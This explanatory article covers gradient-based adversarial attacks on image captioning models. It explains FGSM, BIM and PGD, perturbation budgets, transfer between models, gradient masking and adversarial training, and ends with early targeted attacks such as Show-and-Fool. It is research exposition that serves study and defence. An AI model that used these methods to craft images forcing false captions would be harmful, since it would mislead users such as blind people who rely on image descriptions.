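# Gradient-based attacks on image captioning: FGSM, BIM, PGD and the limits of transfer between models

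## What a captioning model computes and what an attacker may change

An image captioning model, or captioner, takes an image and outputs a sentence describing it. Developers build captioners for image search and for describing pictures to blind and visually impaired people. An adversarial attack on a captioner makes small, calculated changes to an image's pixels, together called a perturbation, so that the captioner describes the image wrongly while a human viewer notices little or nothing. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), Chen, Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a red stop sign, and the captioner Show-and-Tell then described it as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

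Gradient-based attacks compute the perturbation from how the model's error responds to each pixel. Researchers first developed them for image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. The discovery that imperceptible changes to an image can alter a classifier's label dates from 2013, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021). Three methods for attacking classifiers, FGSM, BIM and PGD, followed between 2014 and 2017, and researchers later applied them to captioners. This raised two difficulties. A caption cannot be judged right or wrong as simply as a label can, and a perturbation computed for one captioner often has much less effect on another.

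### From pixels to words

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding one number each for red, green and blue. A captioner usually has an encoder, which turns the pixel values into features (lists of numbers summarising what the image contains), and a decoder, which turns the features into words.

In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built the captioner that most early attacks targeted. Its encoder is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies learned filters to the image in many successive layers. They first trained this network to classify images, then used its last hidden layer, a fixed-length vector, to represent the image. The decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one input at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. It receives the image vector once, followed by a special start word. At every step it outputs a probability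 for each word in its vocabulary. The chosen word becomes the next input, and the sentence ends when the decoder emits a special stop word.

The decoder can choose words by greedy search, which takes the most probable word each time, or by beam search, which keeps the best few partial sentences and extends them all. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 partial sentences and found that greedy search scored 2 points lower on average on BLEU, a measure of word overlap explained below. Show-Attend-and-Tell, a successor from 2015, gives the decoder features for separate regions of the image and lets it weight the regions differently for each word. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) took captioners already trained to predict the next word and trained them further to raise CIDEr, another overlap score.

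Current systems keep the two parts but replace both networks. The encoder is now typically a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and lets the tokens exchange information through layers of attention. An image of H × W pixels with patches of P × P gives HW/P² tokens. In Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 × 896 pixels and patches of 14 × 14 give 4,096 patch vectors, which the model then averages down to 256. A small network, the projector, maps these visual tokens into the space in which a large language model represents text. The language model reads them together with the user's instruction and writes the caption, one word or word fragment at a time. *LRCP* (2026) says most current large vision-language models use this design. *Qwen3-VL Technical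 Report* (2025) describes a typical example, whose two-layer projector merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token. One exception is the 12B model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which has no separate encoder and projects raw image patches straight into the language model.

### The caption loss and its gradient

Old and new captioners assign a probability to a sentence in the same way. They multiply the probabilities of its words, each conditioned on the image and on the words before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so developers work with the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For an image x and a caption of words w₁ to w_N, the caption loss is

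L(x, w) = − [ log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log p(w_N | x, w₁, …, w_N₋₁) ]

Vinyals and colleagues trained Show-and-Tell by minimising this sum over images with human captions. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) minimise a loss of the same form when they connect encoders to language models, although their training captions average 167 words.

Suppose a captioner gives the first word of a two-word caption probability 0.8 and the second, given the first, 0.5. Ignoring the stop word, the loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.92. If an attack lowers these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, the loss rises to −ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 ≈ 2.12, and the probability of the whole caption falls from 0.40 to 0.12.

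The rise in loss does not determine which caption the model outputs. Under greedy search the first word stays, since no other word can have a probability above 0.6. The second word, at 0.2, has probably been replaced, but it may remain if the other 0.8 is spread thinly over hundreds of alternatives. Once a word changes, the captioner conditions every later word on the new one, so one early substitution can change the rest of the sentence.

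To use the loss, an attacker needs to know how it depends on the pixels. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, the reverse of what developers do during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. If the entry for the red value of some pixel is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. If the entry is −3, lowering the value by 0.01 does the same. The estimate is accurate only for small changes because the loss is not a linear function of the pixel values.

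Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the pixel values at once. The attacker runs the captioner forward and stores the intermediate results, then applies the chain rule backwards from the loss to the word probabilities, through the decoder to the image features, and through the encoder to the pixels. Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* that with a recurrent decoder the backward pass has to cover all the time steps, because every word of the caption contributes to the gradient. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Estimating the derivatives by changing each value separately would take more than 150,000 runs of the captioner, while backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass.

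An attacker who wants any wrong caption changes the pixel values to raise the loss on a correct caption. An attacker who wants a particular caption changes them to lower the loss on that caption. FGSM does this in one step, while BIM and PGD take many.

### How far the pixels may move

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could paste in a different picture. The limit is a budget, written ε, that caps the perturbation's size under some norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ budget lets every pixel change a little, while an L2 budget also permits a large change in one spot, provided the rest of the image barely changes. *I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023) combines the two, with a hard L∞ cap and a penalty on the L2 norm. Chen and colleagues set no cap. They add the squared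 L2 norm to the quantity they minimise and report the size of the resulting perturbation.

Norms from different papers are not directly comparable because researchers store pixels on different scales. The table shows the size of the same perturbation on each scale for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The perturbation is at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

| Pixel scale | One step | L∞ budget of 8 steps | Largest L2 norm within that budget |
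|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 8 | 3,104 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 0.031 | 12.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.063 | 24.3 |

All three scales occur in work on captioners. *FDA* (2019) uses a budget of ε = 8 on the first scale. *ADVEDM* (2025) uses 16/255 on the second, a smaller number that allows twice as large a change. Chen et al. and Aafaq et al. both use the third. Lapid and Sipper test budgets from 0.05 to 0.3 without stating a scale. A budget of 0.05 equals about 13 steps on the first scale if their pixels run from 0 to 1, but only about 6 if they run from −1 to 1. L2 norms also grow with the number of pixels, so comparing them can mislead even when two papers use the same scale.

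### Aims, access and transfer

An attacker may try to cause any wrong output, which is called an untargeted attack, or a specific output chosen beforehand, which is called a targeted attack. The target for a captioning model may be a complete sentence or only some keywords, such as "dog" and "frisbee", that can appear anywhere in the caption.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can backpropagate from the words to the pixels. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, and for captioners this nearly always means the attacker has the encoder but not the decoder. The attacker then cannot compute the caption loss, so they target the encoder's features instead. Lapid and Sipper push the features of the perturbed image away from those of the original, or towards those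 of a second image whose caption they want the model to produce. Akhtar and colleagues object to the term "grey-box" because partial knowledge can be extensive, and they classify such attacks as white-box with restricted knowledge.

Developers seldom train a captioner's encoder from scratch, and an outsider can often download the one they started from. *FDA* attacks Show-and-Tell using only the public classifier its encoder started from, not the fine-tuned version. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same vulnerability in current models that use well-known encoders such as CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. An encoder-free model like the 12B version of Gemma 4 has no separate encoder to download.

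A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradients of the victim model, the model under attack. The attacker can instead query the victim many times and adjust the image based on the outputs. Alternatively, the attacker can compute a perturbation on a different model whose gradients are available, called the source model, and try the perturbed image on the victim. The second method depends on transfer, the effect of a perturbation on a model other than the one used to compute it.

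Transfer between captioners needs a looser definition than transfer between classifiers, because two captioners may describe the same unaltered photograph in different words. Chen and colleagues therefore count a targeted perturbation as transferring when the victim produces a sentence similar to the target, even if it isn't identical. Any test that uses this definition has to account for how much the two models' captions differ without an attack. If the source and victim were built from the same pretrained encoder, the test is close to a grey-box attack and provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

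### Measuring success

With a classifier, any label but the correct one is an error, but an image can have many correct captions. Chen and colleagues observe that treating each caption as a class could produce more classes than there are training images, and that many of these classes would mean the same thing. For one unperturbed photograph, Show-and-Tell's three best captions included "A man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court" and "A man holding a tennis racquet on a court". An attack that replaced the first with the second would have changed the output without causing a mistake.

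Targeted attacks partly avoid the problem because the attacker specifies the goal. The strictest measure is an exact match between the output and the target sentence. A keyword match requires only that the chosen words appear. Aafaq and colleagues add graded similarity thresholds for near misses, but even these can be harsh. When the target was a black and white dog sitting next to a bottle, they had to count "a dog looking around with open mouth" as a failure.

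For untargeted attacks, researchers usually compare the output with reference captions written by people and report how far the score falls. The common datasets supply five references per image. The oldest such score is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) devised for machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, it takes the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference, with no extra credit for repeating one more often than any reference does. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced by a penalty if the captions are too short. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. Scores rise with the number of references. A human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four.

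If the only reference is the first tennis caption above, changing "man" to "woman" preserves 9 of its 10 words, 7 of 9 pairs, 6 of 8 triples and 5 of 7 four-word runs. The changed caption gets a BLEU-4 of 0.78, although it now misdescribes the photograph. "Someone is about to serve in a tennis match" might be true but scores 0, because it shares no three-word run with the reference. The size of a drop in BLEU is therefore an unreliable measure of how wrong a caption has become. Papineni and colleagues designed the score for averages over a whole test set and warned that scores for individual sentences would often differ from human judgment.

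*CIDEr*, by Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), presents a metric of the same name made for captions. The metric also compares n-grams, but gives little weight to those found in the captions of many images, such as "on a", and more to those specific to the image being captioned. The score is the caption's average similarity to all the references. On pairs of machine-written captions, CIDEr matched human judgments 72.2% of the time, against 63.6% for BLEU-4. The common variant, CIDEr-D, multiplies the score by 10, so values above 1 are normal. Here too, some papers multiply by a further 100. *Evolution of Image Captioning Models*, by Saouabe, Tizra and Banoui (2026), lists scores of 0.8341 and 137.45 for two captioners on the same dataset.

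Overlap scores suit the single-sentence captions of Show-and-Tell better than the paragraphs that current models write. *CapProbe* (2026) argues that shared wording is a poor measure of correctness, especially for detailed captions, where several valid descriptions may have few n-grams in common. Lapid and Sipper use CLIP to score how well the caption fits the image, without reference captions. A vision-language model can also judge the captions, an approach that *CapArena* (2025) tests on detailed descriptions. *CapProbe* objects that such judges score inconsistently from run to run, and that the reference captions they rely on often come from GPT-style models.

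## 2014–2017: FGSM, BIM and PGD

FGSM, BIM and PGD are methods for finding a perturbation of size at most ε that raises a model's loss as much as possible. FGSM takes one large step. BIM takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient before each, and PGD adds a random starting point. Their inventors tested them on image classifiers, but an attacker can apply them to any model whose loss can be differentiated with respect to the pixels.

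For a classifier that gives label y the probability p(y | x), the usual loss is L(x, y) = −log p(y | x), which is the caption loss for a one-word caption. In the formulas below, y can therefore be a label or a complete caption. The formulas are for untargeted attacks, where y is correct for the image. In a targeted attack, y is the label or caption the attacker wants the model to produce, and the attacker subtracts each step instead of adding it.

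### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method from a linear approximation of the loss. Write g₁ to g_n for the entries of the gradient at the original image, and δ₁ to δ_n for the changes to the n pixel values. For small changes,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_nδ_n

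Under an L∞ budget, each change may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, regardless of what happens to the other pixels. The attacker can therefore maximise each product separately. The largest possible value of g₁δ₁ is ε|g₁|, which requires moving the first pixel value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of g₁. The same holds for every other pixel value, so the best perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient:

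x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The approximate rise in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|), which is ε times the gradient's L1 norm.

Suppose an image has only four pixel values, the gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2) and ε = 0.1. FGSM changes the values by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and the loss rises by about 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the attacker instead changed the values in proportion to the gradient, with the largest change still 0.1, the loss would rise by only about 0.6, because three of the four values would change by less than the allowed 0.1. Under an L2 budget, the proportional step is better, because a large change to a pixel with a small gradient uses up budget that would have more effect elsewhere.

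Real images have far more pixel values, usually with much smaller gradients. If an image has n pixel values and the average gradient magnitude is m, the loss rises by εmn. This rise grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, although no value changes by more than ε. For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a 0 to 1 scale, with a budget of 8/255 and an average gradient magnitude of 0.001, each value adds an average of about 0.00003 to the loss, and together they add 4.7. If the linear approximation held over the whole distance, the probability of the original caption would fall by a factor of more than 100.

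Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If every value in this example had a gradient of the same magnitude and moved by 8/255 in a random direction, the loss would typically change by about 0.01 and would be as likely to fall as to rise. For the same reason, training on random noise gives a network little protection against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

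Those figures are for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. This is 64 of the 255 brightness steps, far more than attackers normally use on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white, so people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed pixels produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the network's average probability for its wrong labels was 96.6%. For one photograph from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a perturbation equivalent to one brightness step changed the label assigned by the classifier GoogLeNet.

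FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget exactly for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, but only approximates it for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave in a largely linear way. They listed the LSTM, which later served as the decoder in most early captioners, among the components that researchers had designed to be nearly linear so that they would be easy to train.

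Later evidence counts against part of this argument. Many networks compute a different linear function in each region of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many such regions, and that FGSM directions cross more of them than random directions do. FGSM can still succeed when the loss is not linear if the gradient at the original image has the right sign for enough pixels.

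### BIM: small steps and clipping

Increasing the budget helps FGSM surprisingly little. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used FGSM to attack the classifier Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even the smallest budgets cut its accuracy by about half. Accuracy stayed near that level up to a budget of 32 brightness steps and approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the images either.

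The gradient describes the loss close to the original image, and FGSM follows it to the edge of the budget without checking whether it still applies. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, recomputes the gradient along the way. It starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) }

Here α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. Clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its value in the original image and within the valid range of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 can move between 92 and 108, while one that starts at 250 can move between 242 and 255. The limits are relative to the original image, so the perturbation cannot exceed ε however many steps the attacker takes.

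An example with a single pixel value shows why smaller steps help. Suppose that adding δ to the value changes the loss by 6δ − δ², and that ε = 8. The slope is 6 − 2δ, so the loss rises until δ = 3 and falls after that.

| Attack | Successive values of δ | Final rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of 8 | 0, 8 | −16 |
| BIM, steps of 2 | 0, 2, 4, 2, 4, … | 8 |
| BIM, steps of 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, … | 9 |

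The slope is 6 at the start, so FGSM moves the value up by the full 8, passes the maximum and ends with a loss 16 lower than at the start. BIM with steps of 2 reaches δ = 2, where the slope is still positive, and then δ = 4, where it is negative. It then alternates between these two points, and the loss at both is 8 higher than at the start. With steps of 1, BIM lands exactly on the maximum, where the slope is zero, and stops. BIM leaves most of the budget unused in this example, and Kurakin and colleagues also observed on real images that iterative attacks do not always end at the edge of the budget.

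BIM's smaller steps take more computing time because each needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16, where BIM takes about 20 times as long as FGSM. But BIM fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM at every budget below 48.

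Many of the errors were trivial. ImageNet has separate classes for several breeds of sled dog, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the predicted label from one breed to another. To force larger errors, Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, which they called the iterative least-likely class method. It lowers the loss on the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability for the original image.

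Iterative perturbations were more fragile than FGSM ones. For each attack, Kurakin and colleagues picked 102 images that Inception v3 misclassified with high confidence, then printed and photographed them. With a perturbation budget of 16, the classifier recovered the correct label for 5.1% of the FGSM images, 60.0% of the BIM images and 87.5% of the least-likely-class images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression also undid iterative perturbations more often. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which a camera easily disturbs.

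### PGD: projection, random starts and restarts

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a standard problem of constrained optimisation and solved it with a standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD). The name refers to descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The update is

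xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

where Π, the projection, replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest image inside it. Under an L∞ budget, the projection simply clips each pixel value, exactly as BIM does. Under an L2 budget it shrinks the whole perturbation. If a step produces the perturbation (3, 4), whose L2 norm is 5, projecting it onto an L2 budget of 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it onto an L∞ budget of 1 gives (1, 1).

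Mądry and colleagues started from a point drawn at random from all the images within the budget, rather than from the original image. This matters, for example, when changing a pixel value by δ raises the loss by δ². The slope at δ = 0 is zero, so BIM, which starts there, never moves. From almost any other starting point, the attack follows the slope outwards to the edge of the budget, where the loss is highest. An attacker can also restart from several random points and keep the perturbed image with the highest loss.

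Under an L∞ budget, PGD differs from BIM only in its random start. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) say so in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* and call the name PGD "somewhat confusing", since BIM also follows the gradient and projects. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, likewise defines PGD by its random start. But usage varies, and Mądry and colleagues themselves describe multi-step FGSM in general as essentially PGD. Unless a paper states where its attack started, its PGD results may come from what others call BIM.

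The loss of a deep network can have many separate maxima, so one run of PGD might stop at a poor one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For any one image, the runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points within the budget, but they reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

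Restarts can still matter, particularly when the model was trained against attacks. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way was 93.2% accurate against a single run of 40 steps, 90.4% against 20 restarts, and 89.3% against 20 restarts of 100 steps each. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also says that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

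### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wanted a strong attack mainly for adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it with FGSM in 2014, giving equal weight to the loss on original and perturbed images. Their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

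Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as a single formula. With θ for the model's weights and S for the set of perturbations within the budget, the developer wants to solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that causes the highest loss for the current weights, and the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep even that highest loss low. If the developer could make the inner maximum small for an image, no perturbation within the budget would cause a high loss on it.

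In practice, the developer runs PGD on each image in a batch with the current weights, updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and repeats this with the next batch. Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, so it isn't obvious that this works. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the perturbation fixed while computing the update, provided that the loss is smooth and the perturbation is a true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network attacked with PGD, but the loss on perturbed images fell steadily in the experiments.

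The table shows the accuracy of three copies of a wide network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under white-box attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The copies differ only in their training images.

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Perturbed with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed with PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

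Training on PGD images gave partial protection but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about 8 points. Training on FGSM images seemed to protect the network completely against FGSM but gave no protection against PGD, so a researcher who tested that network only with FGSM would have concluded that it was safe.

### One step or many when the victim is another model

More steps nearly always help an attacker who has white-box access, but they can hurt when the perturbation has to transfer to another model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first large test of this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used four ImageNet classifiers, trained separately from scratch. Two were copies of Inception v3 with different random initial weights, the third was an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the fourth was the larger Inception v4. Each model served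 in turn as the source for attacks on the other three. For each source, they perturbed 1,000 random images with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

They measured success in two ways. The first, the transfer rate, is the share of images that the victim misclassifies, counting only those that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This corresponds to an attacker who checks each perturbed image on the source model and discards the failures. The second is the victim's error rate on all 1,000 perturbed images. The ranges below cover the four sources in the first column and all twelve pairs of different models in the other columns.

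| Attack | Error rate on the source | Transfer rate | Victim's error rate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| BIM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

FGSM transferred best even though it was the weakest attack on the source model, and the attack that almost never failed on the source transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that multi-step attacks are "somewhat less transferable" and recommended one-step attacks to anyone without access to the victim model. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's weights, one of several explanations researchers have since tested.

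The gap between FGSM and BIM depends on the measure. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the transfer rate is 54% for FGSM and 39% for BIM, but the victim's error rate on all images is 51% for FGSM and 46% for BIM. Selection probably explains part of this, because FGSM fools the source on fewer images, and those are likely to be difficult for many models. The error rates on all images also include errors that occur without any attack, which affect about 22% of images for Inception v3. Compared with that baseline, the least-likely-class attack raised the error rates of other models very little.

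A stricter measure counts an attack as successful only if the correct label is not among the victim model's five most probable labels. By this measure, FGSM produced error rates of 22–30% on all images and BIM 13–19%. FGSM's advantage is therefore larger for serious errors than the 5-point difference suggests.

The experiments of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 suggest the opposite. They computed perturbations on one network and tested them on a second network of the same design, trained on the same original images from different initial weights. With a budget of 8, FGSM reduced the second network's accuracy to 32.9%, while seven steps of PGD reduced it to 6.6%. For a pair of wider networks, the figures were 21.3% and 0.0%. PGD also transferred better between the narrow and wide designs in both directions.

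Mądry and colleagues chose such closely related networks because they expected transfer to be strongest between them. This similarity alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the ImageNet test also included two copies of one design, and FGSM had the higher transfer rate between them. The two tests differ in dataset, number of classes, perturbation budget, step size and starting point, and neither test varied these one at a time.

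On ImageNet, later work has mostly confirmed the 2016 result for plain BIM. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) reports that BIM fooled its source model, a ResNet-18, on every image after two steps, but that perturbations from four or more steps transferred worse than those from one. In *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) computed perturbations on the classifier VGG-16 and found that transfer worsened as they raised the number of BIM steps from 1 to 20. At the usual 10 steps, BIM fooled the victim models 36.1% of the time on average, compared with 51.6% at its best setting.

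A recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), tests the attacks on a wider range of models. It computes all perturbations on a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255 and 10 steps for the iterative attacks. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer, the type of network that most current captioners use as an encoder.

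| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |

FGSM transferred better than plain BIM to all three victims, and even fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the model that supplied the gradients. The third attack changes only how BIM chooses its direction. At each step it adds the new gradient, scaled to a fixed size, to a running total of the earlier ones and follows the sign of the total. With this change, the iterative attack beat FGSM on every victim without becoming less successful on the source model. BIM's weak transfer therefore comes from its particular path through the perturbation budget, not from taking many steps alone. Researchers later made the same comparison for captioners, and there too a result for plain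 BIM or PGD is weak evidence about other iterative attacks.

All the attacks did poorly against the vision transformer. The best of FGSM, BIM and PGD fooled it on fewer than 15% of images, so in this test the difference between the source and victim models mattered more than whether the attack took one step or many.

### Gradient masking

An attack that follows the gradient can also fail because the gradient is misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues, in their report on the 2017 competition, describe it as breaking the attacker's optimisation without substantially moving the boundaries between classes. Perturbations that fool the model still exist, but following the model's gradient no longer leads to them.

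Adversarial training with a one-step attack can accidentally cause gradient masking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on one-step perturbations towards the least likely label. With a perturbation budget of 16, the trained model correctly classified 73.9% of images perturbed this way, compared with 29.5% for a standard model. The iterative version of the attack still reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. Because iterative perturbations transferred poorly, Kurakin and colleagues thought the model had some indirect protection against black-box attackers.

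Two of the three researchers took part in the study that refuted this. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested the same trained model on 10,000 images, using one-step attacks towards the least likely label with a perturbation budget of 16/256. The table gives the error rates.

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
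| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, using the model's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one step using the model's own gradient | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The standard model's own gradient gives a better attack on it than another model's does, but the reverse is true for the adversarially trained model. An attacker who knows all its weights and takes one step does worse than an attacker who has never seen it and uses Inception v4. There had been a small sign of this in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9% of FGSM images made with its own gradient and 19.6% of those made with the original network's.

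The attack in the last row explains the failure. Tramèr and colleagues first moved every pixel value by half the budget in a random direction, then computed the gradient at the new point and used the other half for a normal step. The error rate of the adversarially trained model rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An iterative attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so for this model a random first step worked better than one along the gradient.

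Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Training on one-step perturbations rewards a low loss on the images the one-step attack produces. A model can achieve this either by resisting all perturbations within the budget or by having a loss surface that curves so sharply around each image that the gradient there is useless to the attack. The second option meets the objective equally well and may be easier to learn.

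Their measurements fit this account. A one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss from a strong iterative attack on the standard model, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The similarity between the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient was larger on average in the adversarially trained model, 0.17 against 0.10, but it predicted the loss further away poorly.

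A related effect can make one-step tests even more misleading. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a model on FGSM images, it correctly classified 87.0% of FGSM images with a budget of 16, but only 76.6% of unperturbed ones. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, and the model had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking and recommended that testers use the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. Label leaking probably also explains why the CIFAR-10 network scored 95.1% on FGSM images and 90.3% on unperturbed ones.

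As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed training on perturbations computed partly on other, fixed models. The model being trained cannot weaken the perturbations from those models by distorting its own gradient. With this training, the highest error rate that any of their transferred attacks caused in Inception v3 fell from 40.8% to about 34%. The resulting models remained vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks.

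The random step that defeats gradient masking makes attacks transfer less well to other models. When Tramèr and colleagues added it to a one-step attack computed on Inception v4, the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 fell from 36.3% to 31.4%, and that of the standard Inception v3 fell from 43.8% to 42.6%. In this one-step attack, the random step uses up half the perturbation budget. PGD can correct a bad start in its later steps, so its random start may weaken transfer less.

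## 2017–2019: The first white-box attacks on whole captioning models

In 2017, researchers began attacking captioners by backpropagating the loss on a chosen sentence through the decoder and encoder to the pixels. These early attacks used the same kind of gradient as FGSM, BIM and PGD, but most used a different optimiser and limited the perturbation differently.

In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked DenseCap, a model that finds regions of an image and writes a short caption for each. They took DenseCap's training loss, kept the correct regions, and replaced every correct caption with the same target, such as "the plate is white". They then changed the pixels to minimise this loss plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation. They tried each of five targets on 1,000 images. In all but 17 of the 5,000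 cases, at least one of DenseCap's five most confident captions resembled the target. For three of the five targets, the most confident caption matched the target word for word on more than half of the images. DenseCap still located the objects correctly; in one image, it drew boxes around the plates but labelled each of them "a window on a building".

Three months later, Chen and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a model that describes the whole image in one sentence. They described their method, Show-and-Fool, as the first attack on image captioning, which is true only if you exclude attacks on region captions.

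### Show-and-Fool's objective

For an image x, Show-and-Fool looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂², with every value of x + δ between −1 and 1

The first term falls as the captioner gets closer to producing the target. The second is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation, and the constant c sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. If c is too small, minimizing the sum leaves the image almost unchanged and misses the target, while if c is too large, the attack usually succeeds but distorts the image more than necessary.

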